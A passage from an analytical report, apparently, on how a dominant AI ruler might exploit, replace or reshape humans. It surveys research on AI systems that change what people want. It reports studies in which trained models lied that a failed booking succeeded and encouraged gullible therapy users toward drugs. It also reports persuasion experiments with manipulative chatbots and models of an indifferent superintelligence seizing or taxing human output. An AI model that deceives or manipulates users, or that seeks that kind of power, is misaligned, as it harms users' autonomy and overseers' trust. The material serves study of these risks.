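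A lead of a few months could also come to matter more. If AI took over AI research and made it ten times faster, a developer six months ahead would have a lead equal to five years of research at today's pace. OpenAI's chart already shows some acceleration. By Parekh's reading, its score improved about five times as much in 2026 as in the previous three years combined. But the leader's rivals would speed up too, and a better model doesn't by itself give anyone control of chip factories, power stations or armies. To form a singleton, the leader would have to use its lead to gain such control before its rivals or a government reacted.

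### A ruler that cares nothing for people

If one system does gain that much power, much depends on whether people are useful to it. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, examines this in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), which models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it needs zinc, which people own and which it can either buy or steal. Thompson works through four cases, removing one of humanity's protections at a time.

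**Sanctions.** Governments are still strong enough to punish the machine, but the threat is credible only when punishing it would harm people less than the theft would. Suppose a theft would do people 10 units of harm. If punishing it would do them 4, they will punish, so the machine buys its zinc. If punishing it would do them 15, they will put up with the theft, so the machine steals.

**Rival systems.** In this scenario, no government can punish the machine, but other superintelligences of equal strength rule nearby. People can move some of their production to a ruler that takes less. If the local machine cares enough about its future income, it will take only part of what people make so that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

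Under a lone ruler, or singleton, people can neither punish the ruler nor leave, and in the model they have no choices left to make. The ruler may still do better by taxing them than by taking everything, because if it takes everything, people have no motive to produce much next year and there will be less to take. Thompson borrows this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a settled autocrat plunders less than a roving bandit.

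**A single encounter.** The machine will meet people only once, so it doesn't care about next year's zinc. People can protect themselves by making only enough for their own needs, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. If the machine wants more, it has to pay in advance, which it will do if β ≥ I/E. Here E is what it gains from the trade, I is what it gains by ignoring people, and β is how much it values a delayed gain. If E is 50 and I is 20, β must be at least 0.4. People then get the full price for their zinc, which is more than the lone ruler ever gives them, although Thompson presents this as the bleakest of the four cases.

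### How patient the lone ruler must be

In the third case, the ruler can either seize everything in the first year or collect a yearly tax that leaves people enough to keep working. Seizing everything yields S in the first year but only s in each later year, because discouraged people produce little. The tax yields T every year, where S > T > s. The ruler's patience, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit received a year from now.

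A tax that continues forever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Seizing everything is worth S now and s in every later year, or S + δs/(1 − δ). The ruler prefers the tax when

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

The top of the fraction is what the ruler gives up this year by taxing instead of seizing, and the bottom is how much its takings fall after a seizure. If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5, the ruler needs a patience of at least 70/95, or about 0.74.

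| Patience (δ) | Value of taxing | Value of seizing everything | Better for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 105 | Seizing |
| 0.7 | 100 | 112 | Seizing |
| 0.8 | 150 | 120 | Taxing |
| 0.9 | 300 | 145 | Taxing |

Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass this test easily, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. He concludes that it would rule as a "rational autocrat". He also warns against a safety proposal to build AIs that care only about the short term, which is meant to give them less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. If such an AI did come to power, it would seize everything.

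But a long-lived ruler will be patient only if it also expects to stay in power. If a ruler with a patience of 0.95 sees a one-in-four chance each year of losing everything to a rival, next year's tax is worth only 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71, of its face value, and the ruler does better to seize than to tax. If Tivy is right that a singleton's own parts would turn against it, people might suffer long before it fell, because the threat would make it less patient. A ruler would also be less patient if it had other ways to grow quickly. If it could double its resources every year by building more factories, one unit today would be worth two next year, which is a patience of 0.5.

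### Slavery as an economic arrangement

Thompson fits slavery into the third case. He defines it as an owner having a property right to someone's output and not paying the market price for it. A patient owner would give the people it owned food, healthcare and education wherever these raised the total it could extract in the long run. It would avoid torture to the extent that torture reduced output. He thinks self-interest would therefore protect people against gratuitous cruelty.

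It would not protect them against cruelty that benefits their ruler. Slaveholders in the American South had a financial interest in their slaves' ability to work, and they whipped them to make them work harder. Under the model, a superintelligence could do the same if keeping people afraid took fewer resources than giving them a share of the zinc.

The definition also makes it hard to tell the autocrat from the slave-owner. In the model, people get nothing in return for the tax, so a ruler that takes 30 units a year in tax already owns 30 units of their output without paying for it. A ruler that wanted nothing people made would own none of their output, so they wouldn't be slaves under this definition, though Pettit would still say they had a master.

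### People the ruler could replace

The model assumes that people are worth keeping, which Thompson justifies by comparative advantage. A superintelligence might be better than people at everything, including mining zinc, but it would gain by leaving the mining to them and spending its time on more valuable work, such as designing starships.

That argument leaves out simple machines. The superintelligence could build as many as it had metal and energy for, so it wouldn't have to choose between using human miners and spending its own valuable attention on mining zinc. People also need food, and they take up land and power that those machines could use. Horses could still pull a plough after the tractor arrived, but farmers stopped keeping most of them because they cost more to feed than their work was worth.

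Suppose instead that the ruler seizes everything, clears the land and runs machines on it that bring in 60 units a year. The later income s rises from 5 to 60, and the required patience becomes 70/40, or 1.75. Since δ can't be greater than 1, no ruler would choose the tax. Patience even makes things worse for people here, because a patient ruler would clear the land even if the expense took years to recover, while an impatient one might not.

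Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted machine and people who can neither sanction it nor leave. But a far-sighted machine could produce the same outcome by replacing people. This would not happen if human work stayed cheaper than machine work, or if the machine had so much land and energy elsewhere that Earth wasn't worth clearing. Either is possible, but the model assumes the first without showing it.

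He also considers a superintelligence that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, such as through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater. But a machine that needs nothing from people has no obvious use for their payment.

### People the ruler could change

A ruler that can control what people want has another way to escape Thompson's bargain. People under the lone ruler keep a share of the zinc only because they would stop working without one. If the ruler could make them enjoy mining for its own sake, or not mind losing what they mined, it could take nearly all the zinc every year.

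Suppose that people changed in this way still produce 100 units a year and need 10 to stay alive. The ruler can then take 90 a year indefinitely, three times what the tax brings in. Even an impatient ruler would prefer this, because it gets more every year, including the first. It would accept the tax only if changing people took more resources than the extra 60 units a year were worth, or damaged their ability to work.

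In Thompson's model, only people's reluctance to work for nothing still protects them from a ruler they can neither punish nor escape. The power to reshape wants would let a kind ruler make peace among its subjects, but an indifferent ruler could use it to make them willing to work for nothing. These people might be perfectly content, and their lives would look a lot like Bostrom's "all work and no fun".

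### Rivalry as a source of revenue

Thompson treats humanity as a single player, so his model leaves out competition between people. It still suggests that the ruler would want the largest possible output to tax and would not care which people produced it.

If people competed by spending their output on flattery and lobbying, as in the earlier contest for a house on the coast, a ruler that taxed them would lose output it could have taxed. It would do better to award the prize by lot, and it would stop wars and theft for the same reason. But if people competed by digging more zinc, the ruler would gain from every extra hour of work and have good reason to offer more prizes. Medals and titles would suit it especially well, because they cost almost nothing and people who care about rank will work hard for them.

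Such a ruler would therefore end the rivalry that wasted output and encourage the kind that increased it. If it could change what people want, it might strengthen their desire to beat their neighbours rather than remove it, if envy made them work harder than contentment did. A ruler that had no use for people's work would have no reason to manage their rivalry or change their wants. It might leave them to compete for whatever land and energy it didn't take, and the less it left, the harder they would have to compete.

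## Why a system built to satisfy wants might change them

An indifferent ruler might change what people want in order to take more from them. One built to satisfy people could also have a reason to change their wants, even if its designers meant well. It can raise satisfaction by supplying what people want or by making them want what is easy to supply, and a score based only on how many people are satisfied doesn't distinguish between the two.

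### The cheaper way to satisfy someone

Suppose a household wants a house on the coast, and building one takes 8 units of the ruler's resources. With 2 units, the ruler could persuade the household to want an inland flat instead, and provide the flat. If the ruler's designers score it on satisfaction per unit of resources, the flat scores four times as high as the house. With 240 units, the ruler could build coastal houses for thirty of the hundred households, or make all hundred content with flats and have 40 units left.

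The incentive to change a want depends on whether changing it and satisfying the new one costs less than satisfying the original. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, observe that a system with little effect on people will probably have no incentive to change them, while one that can influence them easily often will. The ruler would build the house if the persuasion and the flat together cost 9, or if automation cut the cost of the house to 1. Abundance therefore weakens the incentive to change people's wants for ordinary goods.

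Abundance weakens a system's incentive to change the wants that wealth can satisfy. It doesn't weaken the incentive to change people's desire for rank, because no amount of wealth can give everyone high rank. The incentive is therefore strongest for the wants that would keep people competing after everything else had become cheap.

The way the system is scored also affects how it might change people's wants. A system scored on the share of wants it meets can raise its score by removing the difficult ones, while a system scored on the number it meets can do so by creating easy ones, such as a desire for new kinds of soap.

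### The incentive in trained models

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can lead a model to act on this kind of incentive. They trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to try to talk the user out of wanting the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

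In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs. Some users were gullible and gave the chatbot high ratings when it encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. Extra safety training did little to stop this, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

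The experiment used simulated users in settings where the researchers expected trouble, so it shows that the incentive can take effect but not how often it does in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a milder result for a preference model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training. The model sometimes gave higher scores to answers that could disempower users, such as those that made a value judgement for them, but it did not strongly favour such answers overall.

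### When the reward function changes

Developers usually train an AI system to maximise a reward function, which gives each outcome a number. The standard mathematical model of this, a Markov decision process, keeps the reward function fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change with the system's actions. Their model tracks the state of the world, s, and the state of the person's mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can change both, with probabilities given by

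T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

where s′ and θ′ are the states at the next step. Each state of mind has its own reward function, so a person may rate the same event highly this year and poorly the next. If no plan is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, someone has to decide which ones count. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

The household on the coast is one of these cases. Suppose it rates each year in a coastal house at 10 for as long as it wants to live there. If the ruler chooses persuasion instead, the household still wants the coast during its first year in the flat and rates that year −5. Its wants then change, and it rates each later year in the flat at 10. The ruler's score over three years depends on which wants the ruler counts.

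| Wants that count | Score for the house (cost 8) | Score for the flat (cost 2) | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current wants, year by year | 30/8 = 3.75 | (−5 + 10 + 10)/2 = 7.5 | Flat |
| Final wants | 30/8 = 3.75 | (10 + 10 + 10)/2 = 15 | Flat |
| Initial wants | 30/8 = 3.75 | (−5 − 5 − 5)/2 = −7.5 | House |

Judging each moment by what the person wants at that moment, roughly as recommender systems that learn from clicks do, rewards influence whenever the later gains outweigh the early objections. The house scores better over one year, the options tie over two, and the flat scores better over three or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the person's average rating after the change would be higher than any plan could achieve without it, a system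 that judges this way and plans far enough ahead will make the change.

In Thompson's model, a long-lived ruler's patience protected people from plunder, but here a patient ruler has more reason to change them. Impatience wouldn't solve the problem either. Only a short-sighted system would choose a clickbait headline, which gets a click but makes readers trust the site less later.

Scoring by people's final wants gives the ruler even more freedom. The household's unhappy first year no longer lowers the score, because the converted household looks back on it with approval. Persuasion would therefore score higher even over a single year. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles this objective, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to influence them.

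A ruler that serves people's initial wants gives the household its house, but it can also keep people from changing. If the household would have preferred the hills after ten years, the ruler would still be serving the old wish, and might gain by talking the household out of the new one. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They imagine Bob, who already believes in conspiracy theories when the system starts to learn what he wants. The system keeps showing them to him, and if he loses interest, it draws him back in. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly warns that a model trained on a person's moral views at one time may not fit that person's later decisions.

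A system that judges outcomes by people's initial wants doesn't always preserve those wants, either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The system encourages him, and he becomes a poet but finds he hates it. The system keeps him writing because the earlier Derek would have approved.

### Five attempts at a repair

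Carroll and colleagues compare five other objectives, which would treat the household as follows.

| Objective | What the household gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the wants people would have had without the system | The house, until it would have tired of the sea anyway | Doesn't help people improve on those wants |
| Serve current wants, but never alter their natural course | Perhaps nothing, since living by the sea might change it | Often allows only inaction |
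| Serve current wants, looking one step ahead | The house, unless persuasion works within a year | Quick influence still pays |
| Serve one set of wants chosen as correct | Whatever the chosen wants favour | Someone has to choose |
| Do only what every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction | Probably nothing | One version can veto what the others want |

The last objective is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The household that wants the coast would veto the persuasion. But a household that had come to prefer flats might find a coastal house damp, rate it slightly worse than no help at all, and veto it. The ruler would then do nothing, even though the actual household would love the house.

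"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" concludes that all eight objectives it examines either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Several also require a comparison with what people would have wanted without the system. This may be possible for a film recommender, which can stop making recommendations to some users and see how their tastes develop. But if a superintelligence ran the schools and chose the news before someone was born, that person would have no earlier wants to compare with, and there may be no population it hasn't influenced either. The superintelligence would have to guess what people would have wanted without it, and that guess would determine how much it could change their wants.

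The mathematics also doesn't show which influence is good. A system that turns a contented man into a conspiracy theorist could be modelled with exactly the same numbers as a treatment that an addict resists and is later grateful for. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story like this can reverse people's judgement of the system, even when the structure stays the same.

### Limits on influence

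Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this framework. They argue that systems which interact with people can't avoid influencing them, so designers should aim to govern the influence. They divide preferences into layers, from passing urges to goals, identity and lasting values, and let a system pursue a person's well-being only within five constraints:

1. It doesn't create too much conflict between the layers.
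2. The person, looking back at the end, endorses what happened.
3. The person's wants don't move too far or too fast from a baseline.
4. The person's factual beliefs don't become less accurate.
5. When the system is unsure what the person wants, it keeps their options open.

The household's conversion to flats could satisfy three of these constraints. Its layers might fit together better without the difficult wish, it would endorse the change afterwards, and the ruler could have persuaded it with true statements. Requiring endorsement afterwards has the same weakness as judging by final wants, because the system has already changed the person being asked.

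The limit on influence and the duty to keep options open would have to provide most of the protection. Kanwal and Tran would cap both how much wants change each year and the sum of their yearly gaps from a baseline. If that sum were capped at 10 units, a shift of 2 units could last only five years. This would stop a sudden conversion, but someone has to set the caps and choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when existing wants are harmful, as in addiction, and that the framework needs further value judgements about which changes count as improvements.

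Preserving old wants has costs too, which three researchers at Google DeepMind studied in a model of people with personal AI assistants. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, assume that each assistant keeps a record of its user's past values and pulls the user towards it. If social conditions change at a steady speed v, one person's values trail behind by

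v(α + λ)/(λw).

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its record, and w is how quickly the person learns from their surroundings. With the simulations' default values (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the person trails by 40v. Without the pull, α is 0 and the person trails by 20v, so the assistant doubles the lag. People may not notice, because they judge the assistant by how well it matches their own values, which are also out of date.

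In the model, this lag counts as a loss because some values are assumed to suit the surroundings best. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that fitting in is always right, and they note that resisting social change can be a moral duty. Under a singleton, the ruler would largely create the surroundings. People could keep up with those surroundings perfectly and still end up with adaptive preferences, without the ruler persuading anyone.

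### When influence becomes manipulation

Carroll and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on manipulation, identify four features that help to tell it from ordinary influence:

- Incentive: the system earns more reward if the person changes.
- Intent: it reasons or plans about how its behaviour will affect the person and so serve its objective.
- Covertness: the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them.
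- Harm: the person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

An AI ruler scored on satisfying people's wants with few resources has an incentive to make those wants easier to satisfy. To test whether it intends to influence them, investigators could change how people respond to its messages and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. An AI that kept trying new messages until sixty households gave up on living by the coast would probably adapt, which would be evidence of intent.

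The other two features are harder to judge. People may be wrong about whether a system has influenced them, and asking them can prompt a particular answer. Judging harm requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, which is difficult under a singleton. Manipulation may also not require harm. Changing the default choice on organ donor forms can greatly increase registrations, partly because people don't bother to change it, and many think the result is good. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there is no agreed definition of manipulation and no reliable way to measure it.

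Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible changes from manipulation partly by asking what people think of the change. People have wants about their wants, as Frankfurt's addict does, and also about how their wants are formed. A household that stops wanting to live on the coast after learning about floods may approve of its new want and of how it came about. If subliminal messages caused the same change, the household might enjoy its flat and still object to the method.

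This test works if the influencer can't control people's standards, but a singleton could make people comfortable with subliminal messages before using any. Investigators could instead apply the standards people held before the singleton arrived, but that would bring back the problem with initial wants, because later generations could never revise those standards.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) puts more weight on the conditions in which people form and satisfy their wants. It argues that satisfying a want the system created isn't the same as helping someone flourish. People also need real options, an understanding of the consequences, the ability to refuse or leave, the freedom to revise their aims, and a part in governing the systems that shape their choices. An outsider could check many of these conditions without deciding whether a coastal house is better than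 a flat. But people under a singleton could neither leave it nor govern it in any strong sense.

### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

Economists argued over a similar problem long before recommender systems existed. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, making him crave silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. If the demons came from nowhere, it would make sense to find him the goods. But if he had cultivated them himself, he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons".

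Galbraith thought rich societies were in this second position. Advertising creates wants directly, and each person's purchases make the neighbours want the same things. He concluded that producers can't justify making more goods by pointing to wants that production itself created. He also thought such wants weren't very urgent, because nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

A ruler scored on satisfying wants with few resources would have different interests from Galbraith's producers. A firm profits from wants that people will pay a lot to satisfy, so it cultivates them. The ruler does better when people have fewer wants, or wants that take fewer resources to satisfy. It could even cite Galbraith's argument in its defense. If society planted most of people's wants, removing a few might seem to do little harm.

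Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) that where a want comes from doesn't determine how much it matters. He thought people were probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learned almost everything else from others. Nobody wanted literature before it existed, and his own taste for Jane Austen wasn't original to him, but this didn't make novels worthless. The argument is just as good under a singleton, which would need a better reason to remove people's love of the sea than that they had learned it from someone.

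Hayek also denied that producers determine what people want. Each producer tries to, but their efforts are "joint but uncoordinated", and consumers can still choose among what they offer. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers wanted. The singleton in this scenario may be able to do that, in which case this part of Hayek's reply would not apply.

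He also argued that when each consumer hears from only one producer, the more powerful example of other people would soon offset that producer's pressure. This is plausible when different producers are pressing different consumers, but not when a single source has influenced everyone.

In Tomašev and colleagues' model, social influence pulls people towards the average of their neighbours' values. Suppose ten neighbours all rate life on the coast at 10, and a campaign lowers one person's rating to 4. The other nine pull that rating back up. If the campaign lowers all ten ratings to 4, the average is also 4, so nothing pulls them back up. Hayek noted that people persuaded by a producer become examples to the rest, so the neighbours could even speed up the change.

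His argument would regain some force if the ruler controlled land and weapons but left schools, publishers and friendships alone, because people would still learn their wants from many sources. But a ruler scored on satisfying people with few resources would have a reason to interfere with those sources. A family that visibly enjoyed its house by the sea might make its neighbours want one too, and each new wish would take another 8 units to meet. The ruler could avoid this by changing the family's mind, or by keeping the neighbours from seeing how happy the family was.

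## What experiments show about AI changing what people want

Researchers have started to measure how well present AI systems can change what people want, mostly by having people talk to chatbots for a few minutes or a few weeks. Some experiments measure choices, such as which book a person takes home. Others measure attachments, such as whether people want to keep talking to a chatbot, or values, the broad priorities that guide many decisions. An effect on choices isn't necessarily an effect on wants, since a bookseller can change which novel you buy without changing what you like in a novel.

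### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who often read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of almost 5,500. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so anyone choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. One group used an ordinary search page. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, and the researchers varied its instructions.

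| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

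The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion scores zero.

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Telling the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled the share of people who took a sponsored book, with no significant differences between the five models. Warnings and labels lowered the share by less than six percentage points, which could have been chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its purpose made it less persuasive, apparently because it toned down its sales talk, but it still did much better than the search page, and only 14.6% of people noticed any bias.

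The persuasive chatbots praised almost every sponsored book, but people were most likely to choose one when the chatbot also raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. A ruler that wanted people to give up the coast might likewise do much to persuade them by describing it without enthusiasm.

After choosing, people could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups, although Salvi and colleagues had predicted that chatbots would raise the share. They interpret this as a sign of real conviction, since people persuaded by a chatbot valued their books as much as anyone else did. But most people in every group gave up their book for a dollar, even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so the chatbots were steering a choice that most people cared little about.

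The researchers then revealed which books they had sponsored and let everyone decide again. Among people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The share barely changed in the search group. Some people evidently minded how they had come to want the book, but most who had kept it still wanted it.

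These results come from one session with one cheap product. People have more reason to check what a seller tells them about a car or a house, so the effect might be smaller there. It might also be larger, because a real seller would promote things that suited the customer, whereas here they were picked at random.

### Opinions and investments

People might be harder to move on politics or money. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each person rated their opinion from 0 to 100. Some then chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly argued for one side, while others turned over cards that also favoured one side. One version of the model was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. Another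 version had the same hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone or make things up.

In the policy experiments, both versions did better than the cards at strengthening people's opinions, reversing them, and getting people to agree to sign a petition. They didn't significantly raise donations to a campaign group, which people believed would come out of their own bonus.

In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 for the Americans, between a safe fund and a risky one. Both versions again swayed them more than the cards did, and made them more willing to stake what they thought was real bonus money on their decision. Results were weaker in a third set of experiments, on food supplements. The manipulative version reversed more opinions than the cards did, but the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions.

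The manipulative version used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies about policy, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Yet the two mostly influenced people about equally, apart from a few measures on finance and health. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt even tended to change people's minds less, though this is only a correlation. A rule against manipulative tactics might therefore leave much of an AI's influence intact, as in the earlier example of a ruler that talks sixty households out of living by the sea using only true messages.

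Someone who moves money to a risky fund still wants to get richer and has only changed their mind about how. Support for a policy is closer to a want, since it can express what kind of society a person would like. But Akbulut and colleagues measured both immediately after the conversation, so nobody knows how many people still held the same views a month later. The effects also differed by country, with India differing from Britain and the United States in most comparisons, so results from one population may not apply to another.

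### Growing attached to a chatbot

A longer experiment found that AI can make people want its company more. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) directly adjusted a model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder by degrees. The warmest version joked, claimed feelings and talked about itself, while the coldest was formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different levels of warmth and had them chat with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people chatted only once.

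At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. People's sadness at the end of their conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warm versions. At the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm version were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no significant effect on this inclination a month later.

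Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people can keep craving a thing they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues found this pattern in 23% of the people who chatted with an AI for a month. They estimate that one more person developed it for every 23 who got a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one. When the warm version also discussed personal matters and the cold one discussed politics, they estimate one more person for every 11.

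Attachment was highest with a moderately warm model, at about half the maximum dose, and people found the warmest version off-putting. The typical model released in 2025 was at a little over a quarter of the maximum, so developers had already come fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment.

People got little benefit from their attachment. After four weeks, the researchers found no difference between the warm and cold groups in depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People who talked about their emotions ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about politics.

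Because people were randomly assigned to the versions, the warm style very probably caused the extra desire for AI company. As with Galbraith's man with the demons, the source of the want was also offering to satisfy it. However, the average effect was small, and most of the evidence is self-reported. One exception is that 44% of people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to those two groups.

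### Choosing whom to confide in

People who want a chatbot's company could come to want other people's company less. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their answer. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

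About 68% of the people who went on to talk to the AI had already preferred an AI, so their preference hardly moved. Among those who went on to talk to a person, about 62% had preferred an AI at the start. The two questions differed slightly in wording, but most of the gap seems to come from people who met a helpful stranger and found they liked it, rather than from AI drawing people away from one another. Whoever decides which conversations people have can apparently move their preferences in either direction.

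People rated the AI above a human listener on empathy and enjoyment only if they had asked for an AI. But another model graded the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had asked for one.

The team also ran a month-long study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The team randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues. A separate question asked whether they would choose a person, so the two percentages can add up to more than 100%.

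| Daily topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% before, 43.2% after | 82.6% before, 72.3% after |
| Anything | 24.9% before, 34.4% after | 80.5% before, 75.1% after |
| Impersonal | 20.2% before, 19.0% after | 83.1% before, 81.6% after |

Using ChatGPT every day changed people's preferences only when they talked about themselves, and most people in every group would still choose a person. Among those who could discuss anything, the drop in preference for a person was too small to distinguish from the drop in the impersonal group.

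The change matters for competition because a friend's time is limited, whereas everyone can talk to a chatbot at once. If people came to want that kind of company, they would have less to compete for. Shi and colleagues didn't test that, however, and wanting to talk to an AI about a bad day is a much smaller change than no longer caring which person one marries.

More than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the study dropped out or missed too many tasks and surveys, so the results describe only people who were willing to talk to a chatbot every day. The survey measured preferences but not whom people actually turned to. It ended on the last day of the chats, so the preferences might have faded a week later.

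### Values during and after a conversation

The deepest kind of preference shaping would change people's values. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, such as whether a man should take a better-paid job in another city or stay where he and his partner liked living. Participants wrote advice on each dilemma, then filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything, and didn't name any values in the instructions.

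After talking to a chatbot, people gave personal goals more weight relative to social ones. Depending on the model, their answers moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further than the reading group's on a six-point scale, a small to medium effect. Most of the shift came from "self-enhancement", a group of values that includes achievement and power. These values are the closest to rivalry, so the chatbots seem to have briefly made people more competitive in outlook, though nobody had asked the chatbots to do so.

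People then spent about six minutes advising on the third dilemma without AI, and afterward the groups' priorities no longer differed significantly. But compared with the reading group, people who had talked to a chatbot had become more alike in how strongly they ranked some values above others, though not in which values they put first.

The experiment had only 50 people in each group. The conversations also took almost four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain part of the shift. The dilemmas were those of strangers. A conversation about one's own marriage might have a stronger effect, or a weaker one if people are surer of what they want in their own lives.

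Values may not always recover so quickly when someone is trying to change them. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues that used a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgements. Five-minute chats with it shifted those judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Rahman and colleagues also cite a 30-minute exercise, done without AI, that still affected people's values four weeks later.

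### Everyday conversations with Claude

Experimenters decide what people talk about, which may make their results unlike everyday life. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analyses 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model sorted them, looking for three ways in which a conversation could leave people less in charge of their own lives:

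- Reality distortion: the AI may give someone a false picture of the world, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
- Value judgement distortion: someone lets the AI decide what is right or good, for example by asking whether their partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- Action distortion: someone hands over decisions that ought to express their own values, for example by sending a break-up message that the AI wrote.

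Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds of severe risk were rarer, though each appeared more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

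These figures count conversations that *could* have misled someone, but the researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, people had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it (one summary of these cases includes the words "it wasn't me").

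The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement, but they warn against concluding that none occurred. They examined each conversation separately and could detect a distortion only if the person expressed it there. Someone who adopted Claude's opinion of their husband might never notice, or might regret it years later without telling Claude. Because people who fully accept a new value have no reason to complain about it, the method is least likely to detect the most complete changes.

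### Whether people want more flattery

Users might reward AI systems for this kind of influence. In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than usual. Users who showed that they had acted against their own values gave lower ratings, but those who had come to believe something false gave higher ones. Training models on such ratings could make the problem worse.

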